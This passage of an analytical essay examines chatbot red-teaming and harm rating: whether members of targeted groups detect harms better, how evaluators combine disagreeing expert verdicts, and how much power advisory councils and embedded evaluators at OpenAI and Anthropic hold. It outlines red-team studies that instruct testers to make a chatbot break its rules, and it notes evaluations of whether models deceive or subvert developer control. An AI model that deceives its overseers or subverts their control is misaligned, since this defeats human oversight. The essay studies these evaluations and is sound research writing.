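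Even so, the study helps to interpret an older experiment. In January 2024 Google DeepMind had 225 people in the United States try to make a chatbot break its rules (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). Each tester received randomly assembled instructions that named a rule to break, how hard to push and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a racial or gender group to target. Members of the targeted group made about half of the attacks on hate speech and stereotype rules, and outsiders made the rest. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

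This is the most direct test of whether insiders are better at provoking harmful output, and it found no advantage. But the instructions specified which group and which rule every tester should concentrate on. If insiders' advantage lies in knowing what to look for, as the cooking question suggests, this design removed most of it. Americans also tend to know the common stereotypes about race and gender whether or not they belong to the group, while outsiders are less likely to know about agoraphobia or Ghanaian etiquette.

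Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their testers' conversations with those of two earlier red-teaming exercises and of conversations that real users had flagged. Their testers mostly produced material on gender, race and medicine, as instructed. Testers in the earlier exercises had looser instructions but still clustered around a few themes, such as help with malicious acts and attempts to extract personal data. Real users most often flagged ordinary advice and recommendations. Loose instructions alone evidently do not lead testers to the problems users encounter.

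### Detection and threshold

The STAR project did find a difference in ratings of the finished conversations. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 38 or 39 per cent for outsiders according to the paper's tables (its text gives 30 per cent). The gap was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a Korean study of stigmatised testers, treats such higher ratings as evidence of expertise from lived experience. They could also mean that members see the same things as everyone else but have a lower threshold for calling them a violation.

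Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) describes sensitivity as how far apart the signal and the noise are in the evidence someone receives, and the criterion as how strong that evidence must be before they say "yes". Here the signal is a harmful reply and the noise is a harmless one. A rater with greater sensitivity is better at telling the two apart, while a rater with a lower criterion flags more of both.

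The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people sorting images into hazardous and safe. Suppose one panel flags 80 of 100 harmful replies and 20 of 100 harmless ones, while another flags 60 of the harmful replies and 8 of the harmless ones. The first panel catches a third more harmful replies, but d′ is about 1.7 for both, so it only flags replies more readily. If it had flagged 80 harmful replies and 8 harmless ones, its d′ would be about 2.2, and it would be better at telling them apart.

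If group members are only stricter than other raters, a developer could get similar results by telling any raters to be strict, but that would not work if group members are more sensitive. A low threshold for flagging harm may still be right where missing a harm is far worse than a false alarm, as with suicide. But false alarms can also hurt the group. A filter that blocks every mention of a slur will block disabled people who are explaining why the word is offensive.

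Raters who flag more harms are not always better at judging what is harmful. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which visual aids led readers to mark more words as biased but did not clearly make them better at telling biased words from neutral ones. DisaBench could have the same problem, but this can't be checked because no panel of non-disabled people rated the same replies. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater, a red-teamer without lived experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category. But this was one person, who saw only the replies that the other raters had disagreed about.

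### What the comparisons suggest

A few studies suggest that group members notice different things than outsiders do. In a sample of the raters' explanations, Weidinger and colleagues found that group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as sufficient. The two groups therefore seem to have differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were.

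*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) found a similar result in 44,813 ratings of online comments about people of colour. White raters gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average, so the targeted groups were not generally stricter. But raters of colour responded more to material that depended on context. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) likewise found only a mild tendency, in some groups but not all, for people to give higher ratings to hatred of their own group.

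*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) comes closest to a proper test of detection. The study collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others, and had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate them out of ten.

| Rater | Average ableism rating, ableist comments | Average ableism rating, other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
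| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments higher, but not the harmless ones. This is consistent with better detection, since a stricter standard alone should have raised both averages. Claude rated both kinds of comment higher than disabled people did. For example, it gave 6.6 to a comment objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism, while disabled raters gave that comment 1.33. But GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, separated the two kinds about as well as disabled raters did, so lived experience isn't necessary to score well on this task.

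The study has two weaknesses as a test of detection. Some of the 25 harmless comments had nothing to do with disability, so even an oversensitive rater would have had no reason to rate them as ableist. Phutane and colleagues also found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which people had called out ableism. Disabled people therefore helped determine which comments counted as ableist, which gives disabled raters an advantage. In the lung cancer study described earlier, researchers could compare both sets of ratings with independent evidence, namely hospital visits and deaths.

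In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. About half had direct experience of the subject, and they found the posts more relevant to themselves but did not rate them as more harmful. A short conversation with a chatbot beforehand about the rater's own life did raise harm ratings, from an average of 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The effect was larger among people who had not been recruited for their experience, many of whom drew on something else, such as their class or where they grew up.

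So recruiting people by identity may achieve little if the task encourages them to apply a rule as quickly as possible. After the conversation, participants rated posts about religion more strictly, but their average rating of posts about gender barely changed and their opinions spread further apart. But the researchers wrote every post to be plausibly hateful and included no harmless ones, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone got better at detecting hate. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

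### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would have disabled people, non-disabled people and relevant professionals rate the same replies under the same instructions. About half the replies should be harmless but similar to the harmful ones in subject and tone, such as a blunt but correct answer about what a blind person can do safely. Researchers could then calculate d′, which measures how well each group distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. They could also ask a random half of each group to recall their own experiences first, to see whether this raises d′ or only makes people rate more replies as harmful.

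The hard part is deciding which replies are harmful without asking either group. An occupational therapist can check whether advice is physically safe, but for pity or erasure there may be no standard other than how disabled people react. A large separate sample of disabled people could supply that standard, but the experiment would then measure how well a panel predicts its community's reactions. That would still be useful to a developer that can afford only a small panel. Statistical methods can help adjust for some raters being stricter than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026), for instance, uses Rasch models to estimate a separate "hate threshold" for each rater and targeted group, although its raters are language models.

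A cheaper test would be to show testers without lived experience the objections raised by testers who have it. For example, if a non-disabled rater passes a reply but agrees with a disabled rater's objection after reading it, the non-disabled rater had probably missed something. If the non-disabled rater understands the objection and still finds the reply acceptable, the two have different thresholds for what is acceptable. Some people would agree out of politeness, so researchers should mix in unconvincing objections to harmless replies and count how often testers without lived experience accept them.

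Asking people to rate finished replies cannot show who would have thought of the questions, so a separate experiment is needed to test who finds harms. Testers with and without lived experience could spend equal time with the same model, with half of each group given detailed instructions and the other half almost none. A mixed panel that did not know who had found each failure would then count the distinct failures it could confirm. If testers with lived experience did better only when they chose their own questions, developers should involve them before writing the test and worry less about who carries it out.

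### What a small panel can support

Even a panel with excellent judgement may represent its community poorly. DisaBench's workshop participants came through an employee network, so people whose disabilities keep them out of work were probably missing. The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India were younger and better educated than their neighbours, and Rastogi and colleagues suspect they had seen more Western media.

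DisaBench's four raters had experience of mobility problems, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision. None was Deaf or hard of hearing, so the finding that 30 per cent of replies about hearing and speech were harmful relies on outsiders' judgements. The raters also tended to give the highest scores to prompts in categories close to their own disabilities. This could help explain why they judged 37 per cent of replies about vision harmful but only 17.5 per cent of those about neurodiversity and learning. Kim and colleagues point out that the gap appears for each model and in nearly every category. But the same few people rated all the replies, so who they were could still have affected the results.

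One blind tester is enough to show that a model gives blind people dangerous advice, but estimating how often a model harms disabled people requires a broader panel. Letting contributors veto a category also requires a broader panel, because a category that seems unimportant to them may matter a great deal to people who weren't invited.

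## What should be done when experts disagree about harm?

Clinicians or disabled people who judge the same chatbot reply often disagree about whether it is harmful, so the developer needs a rule for combining their verdicts. In DisaBench, a test of how models treat disabled people, changing only this rule can raise the share of replies counted as harmful from 13 to 40 per cent.

### Three psychiatrists

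In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 replies from four chatbots. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying the condition, its severity and how openly the imagined user described it. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising on sample replies and discussing their differences. Working alone, they then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors concerned potential harm and six concerned quality, such as empathy, correctness and whether the chatbot was clear about its limits.

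The main measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, nearly as much about self-harm, and least about ADHD. The contrast was modest, with scores differing from the panel's average by about 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

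In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good reply. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. Because a chatbot cannot know a user's circumstances, C also wanted it to state plainly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

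Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not remove it. The evidence for this is strongest for boundaries, but even there the wording of the scoring guide may explain some of the disagreement. The guide reserves a 4 for replies with a "clear role statement", so C may have read it literally while A accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as enough. The harm scores are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw more potential harm than the others, but the guide gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm. If C followed the guide, C was the most lenient of the three about harm.

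Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession. Each also rated every reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings were. Most of the replies were fairly good, and the intraclass correlation is lower when replies differ little in quality, even if the raters' disagreements are small. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no vote counts, but the poll makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists in the study were unusual.

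More specific questions can produce much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations using a 30-item form, with three clinicians rating each conversation. One item was whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Agreement reached 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback between rounds, so their agreement may have come from the company's habits as well as its form. When two clinicians disagreed, their ratings were most often "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a single item could move a rating from one to the other. Their agreement also doesn't show that the form covers the right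 things, since clinicians can agree that a chatbot asked about suicide without agreeing that it should have.

### What an agreement figure means

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and called this "fair". The figure looks far better than the Stanford results, but it makes no allowance for luck. Two people who rated replies at random would also agree on many of them, especially if both approved of nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

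κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians rate 100 replies and agree on 74. If each calls half the replies undesirable, they would both say "undesirable" by chance 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "desirable" another 25 per cent, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68 per cent (4 per cent plus 64 per cent), which leaves much less room to do better than chance.

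| | Each calls half undesirable | Each calls a fifth undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say undesirable | 37 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Both say desirable | 37 | 67 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In the second case, at least one clinician objects to each of 33 replies, but both object to only seven of them. The two clinicians agree 74 per cent of the time, but a developer would learn little from them about which replies to fix.

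OpenAI did not publish a kappa or the share of replies its clinicians called undesirable, so readers cannot tell which column is closer to its results. On a common scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but OpenAI does not say whether it used the word this way.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on harmful counselling replies with those of two experts. Raw agreement was 78 to 87 per cent, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The gap was wider in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), which had pairs of medical experts check passages from chatbots' medical answers for factual errors. The experts agreed on 81 per cent of the passages, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.05. Both experts found an error in 90 of the 114 passages and both passed only two, so they could have agreed nearly as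 often by chance. Pairs of clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more often, about 83 per cent of the time, but their alpha was 0.77 because they spread their ratings over four categories, which made chance agreement much rarer.

If nearly all the replies are of one kind, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero, so a low kappa does not prove that the raters are poor judges. Developers should therefore publish the counts, as in the table above, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

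### How the rule sets the result

DisaBench's pairs of raters agreed that about 67 of the 525 replies were harmful and 315 were safe, but disagreed about the other 143. According to Kim and colleagues, the fifth rater called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe. Other rules for settling disagreements would have given very different results.

| Rule for the 143 disputed replies | Replies counted as harmful | Harm rate |
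|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 67 of 525 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 18% |
| Ask the fifth rater | 124 of 525 | 24% |
| Count them as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40% |

All four figures describe the same models and the same raters. The published figure of 24 per cent depends heavily on one adjudicator, who had experience of red-teaming but not of disability. A disabled adjudicator might have upheld more of the complaints, particularly about subtle harms, which could have raised the rate to as much as 40 per cent.

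Kim and colleagues give separate results for two rules, leaving disputes out and asking the fifth rater. The three models ranked in the same order under both. The choice of rule may therefore matter less to someone choosing between models than to someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

A sensible rule depends on which mistake would be worse. NICE tells its appraisal committees to consider how likely a wrong decision is and what it would mean for patients and the NHS. Similarly, a developer might treat disputed advice as harmful if a user could be burned or poisoned by following it. But if it did this for every dispute, the strictest rater would decide every case. If a score of 2 counted as a failure, psychiatrist C alone would have failed 92 per cent of the replies in the Stanford study for poor boundaries. A developer might respond by filling every reply with disclaimers,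 which psychiatrist B would probably find cold.

### Averaging

Averaging takes little effort, treats every rater equally and cancels out random errors. In the Stanford study, the average of three psychiatrists' scores was considerably more reliable than one psychiatrist's score, at 0.53 against 0.27. By the standard formula, the average of ten similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.79, which is good. Jafari's comment to Stanford HAI that the number of experts makes no difference, whether three, ten or 1,000, is therefore not quite right statistically. But a reliable average only shows the middle of the profession's opinion, which may correspond to a reply that nobody wants.

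On boundaries, for example, Psychiatrist A typically gave a 4, meaning the chatbot stated its role clearly, while C gave a 2, meaning it gave no disclaimer and its advice strayed into diagnosis or treatment. The average is 3, which the scoring guide describes as a partial disclaimer with a mildly over-directive tone, but neither psychiatrist thought the reply was like that. A model trained on averaged scores would learn to produce a compromise that no clinician had recommended. Jafari and colleagues regard averaging as a policy choice, since it determines which mistakes a model will make and which users will bear the risk.

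Taking a majority vote avoids meaningless midpoints, but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that it assumes all raters are equally reliable and make their errors at random. Two sighted panel members could outvote a blind member about whether cooking advice is safe. However, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that only some disagreement arises because the dissenters are better informed or have more at stake.

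### Adjudication

A further rater can help when the first ones overlooked something. Cecil and Freedman's first raters often missed factual errors in long, mostly correct medical answers. The researchers then sent 834 passages for review, nearly all because the first raters disagreed with one another or with a language model. In about 70 per cent of comparisons, the first rater had passed something that a medical expert later called an error. A careful second look at the evidence should settle many disagreements like these, because they have little to do with clinical philosophy.

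But adjudicators disagree too. Cecil and Freedman also gave the passages to professional fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence. The fact-checkers' verdicts differed from the medical experts' in 27 per cent of comparisons, so a chatbot's measured error rate would depend on which group did the checking.

When experts disagree about values, there is no fact an adjudicator could find to settle the dispute. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." They argue that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to give up a defensible approach and would then present the result as agreement. Their argument seems right for disagreements about how warm a reply should be, but less so for disagreements about whether a reply gave a dangerous dose.

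Developers could still improve adjudication by choosing an adjudicator whose experience matches the disputed harm, and by using more than one, as Kim and colleagues recommend for future versions of DisaBench. They could also keep the original ratings. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents' behaviour, records the final verdicts separately from the individual raters' labels. Researchers can then see which raters the adjudicator overruled, and whether this happened to one group more often than others.

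### Keeping the spread of views

Jafari and colleagues would prefer to preserve the disagreement. They suggest that experts state their clinical approach before scoring, so that a developer can record it with each score. The developer might then learn that a reply satisfies psychiatrists who focus on preventing direct harm but not those who want the user to keep talking. Where disagreement is wide, the developer could also send the conversation to a human reviewer or make the model more cautious.

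This method keeps information that the first two discard, but it postpones the decision. A chatbot must give one reply, which either tells the user that it is an AI or does not. A crisis service could favour experts whose approach fits its callers. A general chatbot cannot do this, because its next user might be idly curious or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how a model could switch between clinical approaches during a conversation. Until someone does, a company could choose whichever expert view suits it and truthfully say that a qualified psychiatrist holds it.

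The spread of opinion in a small panel may also be a poor guide to opinion in the wider community. DisaBench assigned two raters to each reply, and a one-to-one split could mean that disabled people are deeply divided or that one rater was tired. Publishing more detail can make the raters identifiable. Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts and the models' replies but not the individual ratings, to protect the raters' privacy. With only four main raters, a label such as "low vision" could identify someone.

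### Deliberation with published reasons

HTA bodies usually settle disagreements by discussion. NICE's clinical guideline committees mostly work by informal consensus. NICE's *Decision-making committees* makes the chair responsible for ensuring that everyone, including lay members, can give their views and that the group can debate its assumptions. If members cannot agree, the committee records why and words its recommendation to reflect the uncertainty. NICE's *Terms of Reference and Standing Orders* lets the chair of an appraisal committee call an anonymous majority vote, but only after considering whether another meeting might bring agreement. After a public consultation, NICE revises the published account of the committee's discussion to cover the issues people raised.

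This method would suit the three psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. They could meet people who have used chatbots in a crisis and discuss whether a chatbot should always say that it is an AI. The group might decide that it should say so once, early in the conversation, because isolated users may otherwise rely on it too much, but repeated reminders would drive people away. Others could dispute that reasoning or produce evidence that users ignore such reminders. They could not do this with the psychiatrists' average score for boundaries, 3.2 out of 5, because it doesn't include the reasons behind the ratings.

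Discussion can also show why raters disagree. A rater who overlooked a dangerous sentence will probably change their verdict when somebody points it out, while one who thinks the sentence is acceptable will explain why.

The main danger is that people give way without being persuaded. Jafari and colleagues kept their practice session short partly because they feared that after a longer discussion they would be measuring conformity instead of professional judgement. The risk is probably greater on a mixed panel, where someone who has had psychosis may hesitate to contradict a psychiatrist. NICE's rules do not entirely solve this problem. They require appraisal committee members to stand by the committee's recommendations and forbid them to speak against these in public. That makes sense for a body that has to give the health service a single answer, but a developer that copied the rule would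 hide the objections it had recruited people to make. It could instead publish the minority's reasons alongside the decision.

Deliberation is also slow. At five minutes each, DisaBench's 143 disputed replies would take about 12 hours, and developers test thousands of replies whenever they change a model. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a practical compromise for labelling toxic speech. After a majority vote, each rater checked the results alone and flagged any they disputed. The group discussed only the flagged samples and those on which everyone had disagreed. They usually agreed, but could record "No consensus" if they did not. Because raters registered their objections before the discussion, a confident colleague had less chance to talk them out of objecting at all.

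A panel could save more time by deliberating about rules. Once it has decided when a chatbot should mention a helpline, other raters or a language model can apply that rule to thousands of replies, and the panel only needs to review the cases the rule does not fit. Deliberating panels have not been shown to judge harm better than voting panels. All these studies measured how far raters agreed, and none compared their verdicts with what later happened to users.

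### Harms that no group would accept

Kim and colleagues suggest that future panels separate absolute harms, which a model should never produce, from preference-sensitive ones, which depend on a community's norms. Advising a blind person to touch a hot pan is an absolute harm. The choice between "disabled person" and "person with a disability" is preference-sensitive because disabled people differ on which they prefer, and no adjudicator can find a term that is correct for everyone.

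DisaBench's ratings partly support this distinction. Raters using the same instructions agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed least about pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters (kappa 0.18). Vague instructions would probably have lowered agreement in every category, so these low figures suggest that disabled people really differ about pity and erasure.

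If raters disagree about whether a model's advice is physically dangerous, one of them has probably missed something, so the developer should treat the advice as harmful until someone with the relevant knowledge has checked it. If they disagree about vocabulary or tone, the developer should keep the range of views and let the model follow any preference the user expresses. A panel should decide what the model does when the user expresses none.

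But developers should not use disagreement to sort harms into the two groups. Denial of human rights was one of the most disputed categories in DisaBench, with raters disagreeing on a third of the replies. Its prompts included a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. Disabled people's right to vote is not a matter of preference, even if two raters disagree about a particular reply. A company that labelled every disputed harm "preference-sensitive" could excuse some of the worst ones.

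A panel separating agreed harms from disputed ones would have to classify specific behaviours, because a topic such as suicide includes both. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should encourage a person to die, but clinicians differ over how firmly it should direct someone to emergency help, and people who fear the police or a forced hospital stay may disagree with the clinicians. The panel would also have to classify the behaviours before seeing any model's scores, so that nobody could reclassify a harm because a model had done badly on it.

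## Who decides what happens to the experts' findings?

If a panel of clinicians and former patients agrees that a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, the company that built the chatbot can still release it. An AI developer usually chooses its advisers, often pays them, and can overrule them without giving reasons. At NICE, a committee separate from the drug's manufacturer decides whether to recommend the drug. NICE publishes the committee's reasons, which the organisations involved can challenge on appeal.

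Patients and clinicians have little formal power in either field. A patient expert leaves a NICE meeting before the committee decides, and OpenAI keeps decisions about its products for itself. The fields differ mainly in who weighs the evidence. NICE committee members with a direct financial interest in a drug must usually leave the room, whereas the managers who weigh a psychiatrist's warning about a chatbot work for the company that hopes to profit from the chatbot.

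The NHS does not normally fund a new drug for general use until NICE recommends it, so a committee with doubts can withhold its recommendation. An AI developer, by contrast, decides for itself when to sell a chatbot, so an adviser who has doubts must persuade the company to give up revenue.

### OpenAI's Expert Council

The best-documented test of an adviser's power at an AI company involves a panel that OpenAI announced on 14 October 2025, a week after its first meeting. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as giving advice, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. They have regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI stays in charge, writing in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

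The council began with eight members from universities, a children's hospital and a health charity, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that OpenAI had not included a suicide prevention specialist, even though a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI could answer that its separate clinician network covered crisis intervention. But the members' profiles list only professional qualifications, so nobody seems to have joined because of lived experience or to represent an affected group. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members and did not explain why the membership had changed. None were from Stanford or Oxford, which had both been represented at the start.

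The council's members did influence some features. OpenAI consulted several of them informally while it was developing parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with the council and its clinicians on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. In both cases the experts were improving features OpenAI already wanted to build.

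### The adult mode

OpenAI's plan for an erotic chat mode put the council in a different position. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan in the same week as the council. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reports that Altman compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films and promised that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

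OpenAI briefed the council on the feature in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They said that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the feature. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story.

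The second warning was easy to check. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports, citing the Journal, that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let through up to 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

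OpenAI continued the work. In early March it postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on things that mattered to more users. It also told the Journal that it still believed in the principle but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Futurism, citing the Journal, reports that the company then hoped to launch in about a month.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists other pressures the newspaper reported. Some employees doubted that the project served OpenAI's mission, and engineers had trouble stopping the model from describing illegal acts. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation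 for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council got the result it wanted, but its objection was evidently not enough by itself, because OpenAI was still preparing to launch two months later. The Next Web suggests that investors may have been decisive. But OpenAI's stated reason for stopping closely resembles the council's first warning. The experts may have slowly changed the company's mind, or they may have given it a respectable reason for a commercial decision. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI published neither the council's advice nor a reply to it. They know about the objection only because a newspaper found out.

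This doesn't mean OpenAI should have been bound by the vote. How much freedom adults should have is partly a question of values, and eight experts on technology and mental health have no special authority to answer it for hundreds of millions of people. NICE's committees can also reject their clinical experts' advice, but they don't sell the products they assess, and they have to explain their reasons.

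### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators have had more independence than the council. The terms have changed quickly for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to a similar rule. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, though it did neither.

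On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much the same access to the company as an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

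The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's permission to publish might have found that harder to say. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know whether the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. Patient experts at NICE similarly can't see secret drug prices, although the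 committee that makes the decision can.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors, introduced in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Particular conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the risks from this | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
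| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
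| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore complain to someone other than the managers it is assessing, although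 a board committee is less independent of the company than NICE's appeal panel is of a drug manufacturer.

Under Apollo's contract, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

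Others doubt that even employee-like access achieves much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too close to the people it evaluates, since by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote this before METR's November reviews, whose public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence. But the objection about authority still stands, because METR can only publish its disagreement. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may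 not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

None of the assessments in the table is meant to examine self-harm, delusions, eating disorders or the treatment of disabled people. Transluce's comes closest, because a manipulative model could be especially harmful to someone who depends on it emotionally. But Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour, and no role for clinicians or affected users has been announced. The omission reflects what many specialists consider urgent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from September 2026, recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

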